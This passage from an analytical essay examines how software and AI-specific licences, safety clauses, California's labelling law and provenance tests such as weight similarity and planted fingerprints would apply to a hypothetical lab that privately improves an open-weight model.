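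Apple relaxed its licence in stages. In *The Problems with older versions of the Apple Public Source License (APSL)*, the FSF judged that version 1.2, from January 2001, had fixed two of the licence's fatal flaws. Version 1.2 still required an organisation to publish any modified version that it "deployed". Apple's lawyers then worked with the FSF on version 2.0, which defines external deployment more narrowly, and the FSF accepted it as a free software licence in *FSF's Opinion of the Apple Public Source License (APSL) 2.0*.

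The Reciprocal Public License kept the wider trigger, so an organisation that deploys a modified version has to publish that version's source. In the Open Source Initiative's copies, *Reciprocal Public License, version 1.1* defines "deploy" to include "any and all internal use or distribution" within a business, other than for research or personal use. *Reciprocal Public License 1.5* also counts every use as deployment unless it is internal research or personal use.

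Lab X could not rely on the exception for personal use, which covers individuals acting privately and not for profit. It would have a better chance with the research exception, but the licence defines research as investigation of the software's own nature, limits and potential uses. Running safety tests on a modified model would be research in this sense, but using the model to write commercial software, attack other people's systems or design the next model would probably be deployment. A developer who adapted this licence for AI would want to specify in the text whether designing the next model counts as deployment, since AI companies may describe nearly everything they do with an unreleased model as research.

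### Objections to forced publication

In a passage that Mitchell quotes, the FSF says people should be free to make changes and use them privately "without even mentioning that they exist". It rejects the Reciprocal Public License as non-free partly because the licence requires organisations to publish versions that they only use privately. In its GPL FAQ, the FSF also says that a program is not free if people who receive it have to notify anyone in particular. Even a licence that only required Lab X to send a confidential notice to a regulator would fail that standard.

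Contributors to Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, reached a similar position. Perens, Akkerman and Jackson, in *The Apple Public Source License*, argued that problems in an early version disqualified it as open source or free software. Bruce Perens was the primary author of the Open Source Definition, and Wichert Akkerman led Debian. Debian's contributors also use two informal thought experiments to judge licences:

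- In the desert island test, a castaway has a solar-powered computer but no way to send anything to the outside world. The castaway must still be able to modify the software lawfully and share it with friends on the island.
- In the dissident test, a person living under a repressive government shares a modified program with fellow dissidents. The licence must not require them to send the changes to anyone other than the people who receive the program, because that could expose them.

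A licence that requires people to publish or report private changes fails both tests.

The dissident test applies to AI with little change. Under such a licence, a group that adapts a small open model to get around censorship would have to publish its methods where the censor could read them. The castaway case is less worrying, because one person with one computer cannot do much to a model the size of Kimi K3. A drafter could limit the duty to training runs above a compute threshold, which would exempt nearly all individuals and small groups. The FSF would still object, since its principle has no exception for large organisations.

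The Open Source Initiative approved the Reciprocal Public License despite the FSF's position. The Open Source Definition has no rule about privacy, so a licence can require people to publish internal changes and still qualify as open source. The definition does forbid discrimination against persons or groups, so a threshold based on computation might be easier to defend than a list of companies that owe disclosure.

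A 2004 post to one of the Initiative's mailing lists, *GPL and internal use*, observed that most software development takes place inside companies for their own use, and that the GPL doesn't require them to publish this software. A company can therefore build its business on volunteers' work and give them nothing back. Dangerous AI is a further reason to force publication, because a model that Lab X never releases or sells can still be put to its most harmful use inside Lab X.

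The objections and the argument for publication concern different people, so I see no contradiction between them. The objections are meant to protect individuals and small groups whom an obligation to publish could endanger, while the argument applies to organisations with enough computing power to make a dangerous model. However, publishing such a model would also give it to everyone else.

### Software terms applied to weights

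Many developers put ordinary software licences on their models. In *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored these licences out of 4 for clarity, based on how well each one defines the rights it grants, covers machine-learning activities and deals with remote access. AGPLv3 scored 3.5, GPLv3 2.5, and GPLv2 and MIT 1.5 each. The team also gave its own ModelGo licences a 4, using criteria it had chosen.

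The GPL has rules for source code and object code but does not define weights, training or distillation. Some of its terms have other meanings in machine learning. GPLv3 has a special rule for an "aggregate", a collection of separate programs on the same disk or other medium, while AI researchers use "model aggregation" to mean combining the weights of several models into one. Duan and colleagues do not think the rule applies to model aggregation, because the merged models are hard to separate, but the licence does not settle the question.

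A more important ambiguity is what counts as a model's source. Duan and colleagues extend the GPL's rules on source code to weights to catch as many potential breaches as possible. *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French consultancy inno3, instead compares weights to object code and treats the training code and data as the source. If weights are source, Lab X could release its improved weights and keep its training methods secret. If they are object code, it would also have to supply the information a skilled person needs to modify the model.

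inno3 has drafted a note that copyright holders can attach to an existing copyleft licence to declare the second reading. It lists the model's architecture, weights, training code, settings, a description of the data and instructions for retraining. Distributors have to provide only what they hold, so Lab X would owe its own training materials but not those of the original developer. inno3 acknowledges that a judge could disagree with a copyright holder's interpretation. The note covers only models that form part of a licensed program, and it leaves the underlying licence's trigger unchanged.

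Duan and colleagues warn that a licensee can close a GPL model without violating any terms. The simplest way is to host the model rather than distribute it. Lab X could download a GPL model, train it further and sell access. Since no customer would receive a copy, the licence would not require Lab X to share its changes with them.

The team also tested the AGPL with a program that represents each step in building a model, applies encoded licence rules and reports the resulting duties. In one test, they combined PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL, with CKIP-Transformers, a Chinese one under the GPL, and offered the combination as a service. The program reported that they had to disclose the source. It reported no such duty when they published only text generated by the combined model, or when they hosted PhoBERT without modifying it.

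These results reflect the team's own encoding of the licences, so they show what the terms plausibly require, not what a court would decide. Hosting an unmodified model matters little, because the public already has that version. The gap for generated text is more serious, because Lab X could keep an improved AGPL model private and sell the reports or software that the model writes.

### Three licences designed for AI

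Several groups have drafted licences to address these gaps. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* adapts network copyleft to models, and at least one model on Hugging Face includes a copy. Duan's team worked with a law firm on the ModelGo licences, which offer options for attribution, non-commercial use, no derivatives, responsible use and open source. One of them, MG-BY-OS, requires attribution and source disclosure. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026), from Yale's Digital Ethics Center, proposed the Contextual Copyleft AI licence (CCAI), which developers would apply to code so that the licence's terms also cover models trained on that code.

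**What counts as a derivative.** Under the Fair AI licence, modifying a model includes training it further or combining it with another model. The licence defines a model to include weights, checkpoints and the optimizer states needed to resume training, so Lab X's further training clearly counts. CCAI starts earlier, with the training data. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET, it applies to any model, dataset or AI system trained on the covered software or its output.

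Whether a licence can cover distillation remains disputed. In December 2025, after comments from reviewers, Duan's team removed distilled models from the definition of derivatives in two of its licences. Participants in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Distillation and OSS Licensing* asked whether an open-source licence may impose conditions on distillation, and whether such a clause would have any effect under copyright law. One of them thought there was no global consensus. The Fair AI licence covers any model "based on" the original but claims no rights over outputs, so Lab X has a good argument that it may train a new model on them.

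The Fair AI licence requires the maker to supply source, defined as the preferred form for making modifications. This definition includes models but excludes training datasets, and Lab X could argue that the weights alone are enough. CCAI requires the training code, a description of the data, the parameters and the architecture. Outsiders could then test the result and learn much more about how Lab X obtained its improvement.

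Duties under the Fair AI licence apply when someone passes on a copy or lets users interact with a modified model over a network. In the second case, Lab X can choose to provide only the derived model. MG-BY-OS also covers services. When Duan and colleagues tested hosting an unmodified MG-BY-OS model, their program reported a duty to disclose source. It reported no such duty in the AGPL test.

CCAI has the widest trigger of the three. It provides a clause that developers can add to a licence such as the AGPL, and OpenNET's translation of the clause treats network access to a model or its output as distribution. This closes at least part of the gap that Duan and colleagues found, since Lab X could no longer avoid the duty by offering customers only the model's answers. The translated clause also says that any resulting model must be published on terms no stricter than the original licence.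 This probably applies only once the developer distributes the model, because the sentence about network access would have little purpose if every model had to be published, including those for internal use.

The Fair AI licence makes its rules both conditions of the permission and contractual promises, so a licensor could try to enforce them in court as either. But someone who breaks the notice rules has 30 days after a written complaint to take all practical steps to comply. Lab X could sell access in breach of the licence, wait for a complaint and then release the model without losing its permission. Another clause lets users choose the AGPL's terms instead, and Lab X could do so to bring back the uncertainty about what "training" and "source" mean.

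The doubt about copyright in weights applies to both the Fair AI and ModelGo licences. CCAI relies on copyright in code, which is more secure, but it works only if AI developers need permission to train on that code. The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports that CCAI's authors consider it legally permissible only if training on protected code is not fair use. *Share Alike and ML* describes a similar arrangement for Creative Commons works, in which AI developers would get permission to train in return for sharing the resulting model.

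inno3 raises another objection to CCAI. The licence may cover more than the software it accompanies, and the Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to impose its terms on independent works. Shanklin and colleagues themselves accept that open AI carries greater risks of misuse than ordinary open software, and they want regulation alongside the licence.

The Open Source Initiative has been slow to decide on ModelGo. Duan first submitted licences in February 2025 and sent a third resubmission that December, containing two permissive versions, MG0-2.0 and MG-BY-2.0, which no project was using at the time. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer on the review list, worried that the liability clause's reference to outputs might imply that the licence did not otherwise permit people to create them, though she would not have rejected it for that reason. In a message to the review list on 26 July, Duan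 (2026) complained that the process had been frozen for about two months and asked for the licences to be approved or rejected. The December submission did not include MG-BY-OS, so approval would not establish that ModelGo's source-disclosure option qualifies as open source.

### What Lab X would have to publish

The table applies these licences to Lab X's three choices. It assumes that each licence is enforceable and that its terms cover weights. The CCAI row also assumes that Lab X trains on code under that licence.

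| Licence | (i) Internal use only | (ii) Selling access | (iii) Releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Nothing | Nothing | Existing notices; Apache 2.0 also requires notices of changes |
| GPLv3 | Nothing | Nothing | Source for everyone who receives a copy |
| AGPLv3 | Nothing to outsiders | Source for all remote users | Source for everyone who receives a copy |
| Apple Public Source License 1.2 | Source of any version it deploys | Source | Source |
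| Reciprocal Public License | Source, unless the use is internal research | Source | Source |
| Fair AI Public License | Nothing to outsiders | The derived model, for all users | The model and other source, without datasets |
| MG-BY-OS | Nothing | Source | Source |
| CCAI | Nothing, on the likelier reading | Weights, architecture, training code and a description of the data | The same as for selling access |

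The choice of licence matters most when Lab X sells access. MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL allow it to keep all its work private, while the AGPL and the three AI licences require it to share at least some of that work with customers. If Lab X releases the weights anyway, copyleft mainly adds a right for others to build on them and, depending on how the licence defines source, some information about the training.

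Only the early Apple terms and the Reciprocal Public License would require Lab X to publish anything when its use is purely internal, and both were written for ordinary software. None of the three AI licences clearly does so. Their drafters could have included such a requirement, since copyright also covers private copying and adaptation. The Fair AI licence already defines training as modification, so a short amendment could make the duty to publish begin when Lab X finishes a training run. Such a licence would fail the FSF's definition of free software and both of Debian's tests, and Lab X could ignore it with little risk of discovery.

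## Writing safety conditions into a licence

The licences in the table require people to share their work, but none of them requires Lab X to make its model safe. A developer could instead let Lab X keep its work private on condition that it takes certain precautions.

### A self-propagating safety licence

Vendrov and Kozak, in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, proposed making such conditions spread to derivatives, as the GPL's terms do. They observed that AI researchers build on each other's code and pretrained models, and that they release almost all of this material under permissive licences. If most of it carried a safety licence instead, the builders of the first AGI system would more likely be bound by its terms. They suggested several clauses but left the legal wording to others:

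- **Virality.** Anyone who builds on the code or model must publish the results under the same licence or a more restrictive one.
- **Audit.** Developers let an outside body check their safety work. A company, a university or a regulator could do this. Vendrov and Kozak thought full public transparency would tell malicious people too much about how a system works.
- **Review before release.** A developer shows the model to a safety researcher from a pool of outside reviewers. Alternatively, it gives the community a week's notice and a detailed description of the model, without the exact code or weights.
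- **Best practices.** Developers follow a fixed list, which might include red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its faults) and training the model to withstand such attacks.
- **Windfall sharing.** A company that becomes successful enough gives away part of its earnings, either to the world at large or to non-profits and AI safety organisations.
- **Joining the leading project.** This follows OpenAI's charter, in which the company commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.
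- **Later versions that bind.** Programmers who use the GPL often let users choose any later version of it. Vendrov and Kozak considered making the latest version binding on everyone, so that drafters could add safety measures that nobody has invented yet.

The virality clause is ambiguous. Read literally, it would force Lab X to publish a dangerous model, which the review clause is meant to prevent. If it only means that published results must carry the licence, it does not affect a model that Lab X keeps to itself. The review clause also applies only if Lab X plans a release. The audit and best-practice clauses are more useful against secret work, because a drafter could make them apply from the start of training.

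One commenter objected that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own closed versions. The commenter thought Google was unlikely to let such a licence into its code when it had the data and engineers to build a replacement. Vendrov replied that companies fear the GPL because it could force them to hand proprietary software to competitors, whereas most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead. The exception was binding later versions, which a company might feel gave a third party too much control over its future. The commenter agreed that the comparison with the GPL had been too hasty.

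Another commenter's claim that companies could keep all their profits if they followed the safety rules is true of testing and audits. But windfall sharing takes part of the profits, and joining the leading project could require a company to give up its whole business. I think these two clauses would put companies off at least as much as the GPL does.

Another objection was that broad principles are hard to turn into terms that a company's lawyer could apply. Vendrov and Kozak's examples included upholding user agency and protecting human rights. They had partly anticipated this, noting that environmental treaties seem to work best when they set specific milestones. But they also pointed to the Helsinki Accords, a non-binding agreement that gave legitimacy to Soviet dissidents. They therefore wanted a licence to contain both principles and enforceable clauses, and to make clear which were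 which.

### Licences that forbid listed uses

Many developers have adopted narrower safety conditions through use-restricted licences, which let people use and change a model for anything except a list of forbidden purposes. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which date from 2018. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, sorted 77 clauses from seven use-restricted licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, also forbids using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

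The restrictions pass to derivatives in much the same way as copyleft terms. Under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the same restrictions in their own terms. The licence defines distribution to include providing access over a network, and derivatives to include models trained to imitate the original's outputs. It does not require anyone to share source code or weights, so a lab could sell access to a closed derivative as long as it passed the restrictions on to its customers.

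Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable use policy, and Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks that policy. A derivative model can be subject to more than one set of terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled some of its models into other companies' base models, and that the resulting models carry both the MIT licence and the terms of the original base.

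These licences control what people do with a model, not how capable they make it. If Lab X secretly trains a much stronger derivative and uses it for research, it probably breaks none of the usual restrictions. If it uses the model to break into other people's computers, it breaches the licence, but that is already a crime in most countries.

### Arguments over use restrictions

Critics find many of the restrictions vague. A ban on breaking the law, for example, may not specify whose law applies. That would matter to the dissidents in Debian's thought experiment, whose government may have outlawed what they are doing.

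Use restrictions also conflict with the Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. A developer can't avoid the conflict by publishing a separate policy alongside an open-source licence. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, lists all the conditions for redistribution and does not require users to accept it, which leaves no room for extra limits. Alibaba nevertheless publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which are under Apache 2.0, and the model cards (the descriptions on their download pages) do not mention it. Someone who downloads Qwen could reasonably believe that Apache 2.0 contains all the terms. The GPL goes further and forbids added restrictions, so a developer generally cannot distribute a program that combines someone else's GPL code with RAIL code.

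Most of the burden falls on honest users, who read the terms and try to comply, while someone planning an attack can ignore them. The variety of licences adds to this burden. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released projects under use-restricted licences. One said licensing was outside the team's expertise, and another worried that people could not tell one modified licence from the next. McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses, with tools for adding restrictions in fields such as medicine.

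One argument for keeping use restrictions in licences is that developers can act sooner than legislators and know their own models' weaknesses. For example, a translation system that makes frequent mistakes may be fine for leisure but dangerous for medical documents, and a general statute may not draw that distinction.

Chae and colleagues concede that developers will struggle to detect breaches and sue over them, but argue that use policies can still set norms. A download page can require people to acknowledge the restrictions, users can report misuse, and a hosting site can remove models that people repeatedly misuse. One commenter on Vendrov and Kozak's proposal thought that even an unenforceable licence would put a reminder about safety at the top of every repository. This is plausible, but Chae and colleagues leave the question of whether such policies reduce misuse to future research.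 Norms also work best where other people can see what someone is doing, so they are a weak check on internal deployment.

### Terms that a statute requires

California has made one kind of licence term compulsory. Its 2024 AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to embed a machine-readable label in the images, video and audio, but not the text, that their systems create. The label identifies the system and records when it made the content.

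The Act's main duties began on 2 August 2026. At first they applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold as soon as the governor signed it on 30 September. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with a temporary exemption for assistive technology.

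Under the original text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee, by contract, to keep the labelling feature. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled the feature, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

Legislators narrowed this duty while working on SB 1000. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) analysed the June draft, which shortened the deadline to 72 hours but required providers to act only against an "identifiable" licensee. It also stated that providers did not have to monitor or investigate licensees. WITNESS (2026), a video-focused human rights group, wanted to widen the compulsory licence term so that a system making minor edits to labelled content would update the label and keep a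 link to the original.

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, an image-model company, objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so a provider cannot withdraw them as the Act demands. Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied that GitHub had misdescribed how free software licences work, and that the AI systems at issue were not free software anyway. The GPL does end the permission of anyone who breaks its terms, but MIT and Apache 2.0 do not require licensees to keep a labelling feature, so removing one does not break their terms.

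The blog post *Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, which examined the August draft, concluded that the revocation duty would hardly affect someone who publishes weights under a permissive licence. Such a developer usually doesn't know who its users are and would have no duty to find out. Anyone with the weights could remove the labelling step in an afternoon. According to the post, a separate rule would probably cause more trouble. It begins on 1 January 2027 and prohibits hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that do not add the labels. A site can take a model down without any legal claim on its users, though this doesn't affect copies they already have.

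A legislature could use the same method to require safety tests. Developers would then lose fewer users by including the term in their licences, since their competitors would have to include it too. California's labels are easier to check than a safety test would be, because anyone can examine a published image. The Act would not apply if Lab X used an image generator only internally, because the public could not access the system.

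### What developers choose

Most popular models have permissive licences. Chae and colleagues found that 307 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 of the 500 had an acceptable use policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and weights each model by its number of downloads.

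| Study | What it counts | Permissive or open use | With use restrictions | No licence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 174,163 licensed repositories, January 2024 | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) | 24.0% (RAIL only) | Excluded |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads in 2025 | 55.1% | 9.7% | 31.2% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 61.4% | 21.2% | 15.0% |

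The studies in the table counted different things, so it does not show that use restrictions became less common and then recovered. McDuff and colleagues counted every repository equally, however few people used it. RAIL's share of repositories grew from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. Image generators used it most, and Stable Diffusion's licence required people who shared their own versions to pass the restrictions on. When the team counted downloads instead, RAIL ranked fourth rather than second.

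The other two studies differ for similar reasons. Chae's team counted each of its 500 models equally, however popular it was, while Longpre's team counted downloads. If the most popular models tend to have permissive licences, use restrictions will cover a smaller share of downloads than of models. Longpre's team also counted no more than one download per user per day, and had people label the licences for a sample that covered about half of all downloads. Chae's team included Google's Gemma models, whose use policy is separate from their licence, and another team might have classified them differently.

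A table by Longpre and colleagues shows that open-use licences fell only slightly, to about 0.9 times their earlier share, although the text describes a steep decline. The share of downloads with an acceptable use policy fell by the same factor. Licences that require attribution grew from 0.2% of downloads up to 2022 to 3.0% in 2025, and more downloads had no documented licence. These figures are not evidence that safety conditions are spreading among the models people use most.

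Some companies add conditions to protect their revenue. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one paragraph to the MIT licence. The paragraph, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence, which Moonshot published on Hugging Face in July 2026, keeps that rule and adds a stricter one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Meta set a much higher threshold for Llama, requiring a commercial agreement only above 700 million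 monthly users, according to The Indian Express.

If Lab X sold access to an improved Kimi K3 and earned enough, it would have to approach Moonshot. Moonshot would learn that Lab X was using the model commercially, though not necessarily how capable the new version was. Both revenue rules exempt internal use. The licence has no safety terms beyond a requirement to obey the law.

Other drafters have adapted permissive licences to AI without adding restrictions. The Linux Foundation published OpenMDW in 2025. It covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation together, and grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. People who redistribute the material must keep the licence and the notices of origin, and they lose their permission if they sue someone, claiming that the material infringes their rights, unless the other side sued first. The licence places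 no restrictions on outputs. OpenMDW solves many of the problems of applying software licences to weights, but it would let Lab X keep every improvement secret.

A company choosing between two similar models has a good reason to pick the one with fewer conditions. Lab X has an even stronger reason if a condition would expose its work, and it could start from the MIT-licensed GLM-5.2, for example. A strict licence therefore affects Lab X only to the extent that the model is better than permissively licensed alternatives. Moonshot's terms suggest that the developer of a very strong model can ask for more, but Moonshot asked for money and publicity, which most companies will accept more readily than an inspection. If only one developer adopted a safety licence, the main effect would probably be that Lab X used another model.

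### Turning "develop safely" into a clause

Even if the leading developers agreed on a common safety licence, a clause requiring Lab X to "develop safely" would be of little use, because Lab X could sincerely claim to have complied whatever it did. A more specific clause can still leave out something important. The revision of Apache 2.0 proposed by Chae and colleagues lets the developer end the permission of anyone "found to be in material breach" of the use policy, but it doesn't specify who makes that finding.

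An enforceable clause needs a threshold, an act that triggers the duty, a deadline, evidence and a judge. It might read:

> Permission to train this model is conditional on the following duties, which begin when you and the companies under common control with you have used more than 10²³ FLOP in total to train this model or its derivatives, including computation used to generate training data and practice attempts. Within 14 days of passing that amount, and before you use the resulting model for anything except testing, you must run the cyberattack and biological-weapons tests in the schedule and send the results to the reviewer, an organisation named in the schedule and independent of both parties. You must keep the training logs, the test records and a copy of the tested weights for three years, and let the reviewer inspect them on request. The reviewer decides within 30 days whether you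 have complied. If you have not, your permission to train and use the model is suspended until you do.

The threshold is meant to exempt small projects. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. By the 6 × N × D rule, training it on another 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/5,000 of the threshold. Lab X would reach the threshold after training the model on about 520 billion tokens, which takes about 3.5% of the computation needed to pretrain it on 15 trillion.

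Training triggers the duty, so it applies even if Lab X never releases the model or sells access to it. The opening words are meant to make the duty a condition rather than a covenant. Lab X reports only to the reviewer, so reporting doesn't make a dangerous model public. The FSF would still reject the licence as non-free.

The clause has several gaps. A developer can remove a model's safety training with far less computation than the threshold. Lab X could make the model more capable without further training, by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. The lab could also stop just short of 10²³ FLOP, or share the work with a partner it does not control. Distillation might also fall outside the clause.

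Even full compliance would not make the model safe, since Lab X only has to run the tests and report the results. A drafter could add a pass mark, but the reviewer would then need tests that Lab X could not easily train its model to pass. The reviewer also would not know to ask for the logs of a training run that Lab X had never reported.

The threshold would also become outdated as training methods improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year for the same result, after three years Lab X could stay under 10²³ FLOP while making an improvement that once took eight times as much computation. Vendrov and Kozak's clause on later versions would let drafters lower the threshold, but companies would then have to accept limits they had not seen when they chose the model.

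## Tracing models built from public weights

A licence condition on training does little unless someone can trace a lab's model to the public weights it was built from. Developers who publish derivatives often name the parent model, and researchers have used these declarations to check whether licence terms carry over from one model to the next. If a developer hides the parent, an investigator has to infer it from the new model's weights or behaviour.

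### Licence terms in published derivatives

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected metadata on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the tags in which uploaders name a base model to draw family trees. They compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child's differed from its parent's in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

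A different licence is not always a breach, but the changes mostly ran in one direction. The team arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order. Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences came near the beginning, and Apache 2.0 and several copyleft licences came later. Developers who replaced the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the original agreement.

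A derivative's model card was also shorter than its parent's, by about half on average, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". An investigator who starts from a distant descendant may therefore find little about how it was made.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into applications on GitHub. They selected 9,112 models that had more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They then parsed each file to confirm that the program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories. The team compared each model's licence with the application's, using its own table of compatible licences, and found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications, or 35.5%. In 85% of these conflicts, a model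 with a licence written for machine learning, often with use restrictions, went into an application with a permissive licence.

The result depends heavily on which compatibility table is used. The conflict rate was 3.2% with the European Union's table and 1.1% with one from an earlier research project. Jewitt and colleagues argue that tables designed for ordinary software miss the duties in AI licences, which commonly require applications to include the model's original terms. That criticism is fair, but 35.5% may also be too high, because many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face when they run and contain no copy of its weights. Their developers may not have distributed anything that the model's licence covers. The figure is better evidence that applications omit models' restrictive terms than that a third of programmers broke a licence.

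Even the notices that permissive licences require are often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) linked datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications that used those models, forming 124,278 complete chains. In the chains where all three parts had a permissive label, only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better. Seven of the 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations had both.

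The team then checked whether notices from the few datasets and models with complete paperwork appeared further down the chain. Of 58 links from such a dataset to a model, 16 (27.59%) kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. If the two steps were independent, about 1.6% of chains (0.2759 × 0.0575) would keep the notice at both.

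Whether an application keeps licence notices is probably related to whether its dataset and model had complete ones. Where both did, 12 of 27 applications kept both notices. Careful developers may prefer well-documented material, although 27 applications are too few to show much. The 5.75% figure is also harder to interpret because of programs that only fetch a model when they run, whose developers may have had no duty to reproduce the model's notice.

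All these audits rely on what uploaders declare. Jewitt and colleagues found that uploaders listed a training dataset for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face and a base model for 29.6%. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) present SemFin, a tool that predicts some of the missing information. Models usually come with a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers. SemFin bases its predictions on which settings appear in this file and on the model's Hugging Face tags. It correctly predicted the model's type 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time.

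SemFin more than doubled the number of licence histories the team could follow, from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with an incompatibility rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. This might suggest that developers who leave the labels blank behave much like everyone else, although some of the similarity comes from the method, because SemFin learned to predict licences from models that had labels. The tool is useful for tracing models whose uploaders carelessly left out labels, but someone who wants to hide a model's parent can edit the configuration file or keep it private.

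Audits of public repositories cannot detect secret derivatives. If Lab X downloads a model and uploads nothing, the audits don't count it as either complying with the licence or violating it. They show only how people treat licence terms when anyone can check, which may differ from how they behave in secret.

### Comparing the weights

Provenance tests check a model for traces of the model it was built from. Most of them need access to the suspect model's weights. The simplest test compares cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file, and recognises only exact copies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash, an American delivery company, told congressional investigators that it validates model files with hashes. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so this method cannot recognise a model that someone has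 trained further.

To find derivatives, an investigator can measure how similar two sets of weights are. One common measure is cosine similarity. The investigator writes matching parts of the two models as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The top of this fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of *n* random numbers centred on zero usually score no further from zero than a few times 1/√*n*. For a million weights, 1/√*n* is 0.001, so a score of 0.5 would be practically impossible by chance.

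However, trained weights are not purely random, and unrelated models may resemble each other because they perform similar tasks. The investigator therefore needs similarity scores from models known to be unrelated before deciding which scores are suspicious.

A statistical independence test can avoid this guesswork by checking whether two models began from separate random weights. Units within a layer of a neural network can be reordered without changing the network's answers, as long as the connections are adjusted to match. Separately trained models would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a derivative usually keeps its parent's order because further training adjusts the units gradually without swapping them around.

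The investigator first measures how well the units match in their actual positions, then shuffles one model's units at random and measures again, perhaps 999 times. The p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this good if the models are unrelated, is

(1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If none of the 999 shuffles does as well as the actual order, the p-value is 1/1,000. An investigator who accuses developers only at that level will wrongly flag at most one in 1,000 unrelated pairs of models, whatever data the developers used. This guarantee holds only if the starting weights were random and training did not favour particular positions.

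This test requires both sets of weights, and the basic version also requires layers of the same size. A match suggests a shared starting point but does not show who copied whom, since both models may descend from a third. Release dates can help settle the order. The size of the weights might also help, since Laufer and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models with larger weights tend to be nearer the top of a family tree. An independence test would probably miss distillation if the new model starts from fresh random weights.

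Heavy further training makes a match harder to find, but how much harder depends on how far the weights move. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools, trained a model with about a trillion parameters by reinforcement learning. After each training step, Cursor sent the changes in the weights to the computers that were generating new practice attempts. Although the training could alter every weight, the changes compressed to a few gigabytes. A trillion weights would fill about a terabyte at one byte each, so each compressed update was probably less than 1% of the model's size.

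Many small updates can add up to a large one, and Cursor had already trained the model on a lot of code before this stage. Cursor's figures therefore make it plausible, but do not prove, that a trace of the original would survive. People can also disguise weights deliberately, so failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Testing a model through its answers

If Lab X sells access to its model but keeps the weights private, outsiders can only send it questions. The original developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before release, which means training its own model to give particular replies to secret, unusual prompts. It can later send those prompts to suspect models and check for the same replies.

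Suppose a developer plants ten prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the planted reply to each. The developer decides to treat three or more matches as a positive result. If the chances are independent, an unrelated model will reach three matches about once in 9,000 tests. A derivative can lose some of the planted replies and still be caught:

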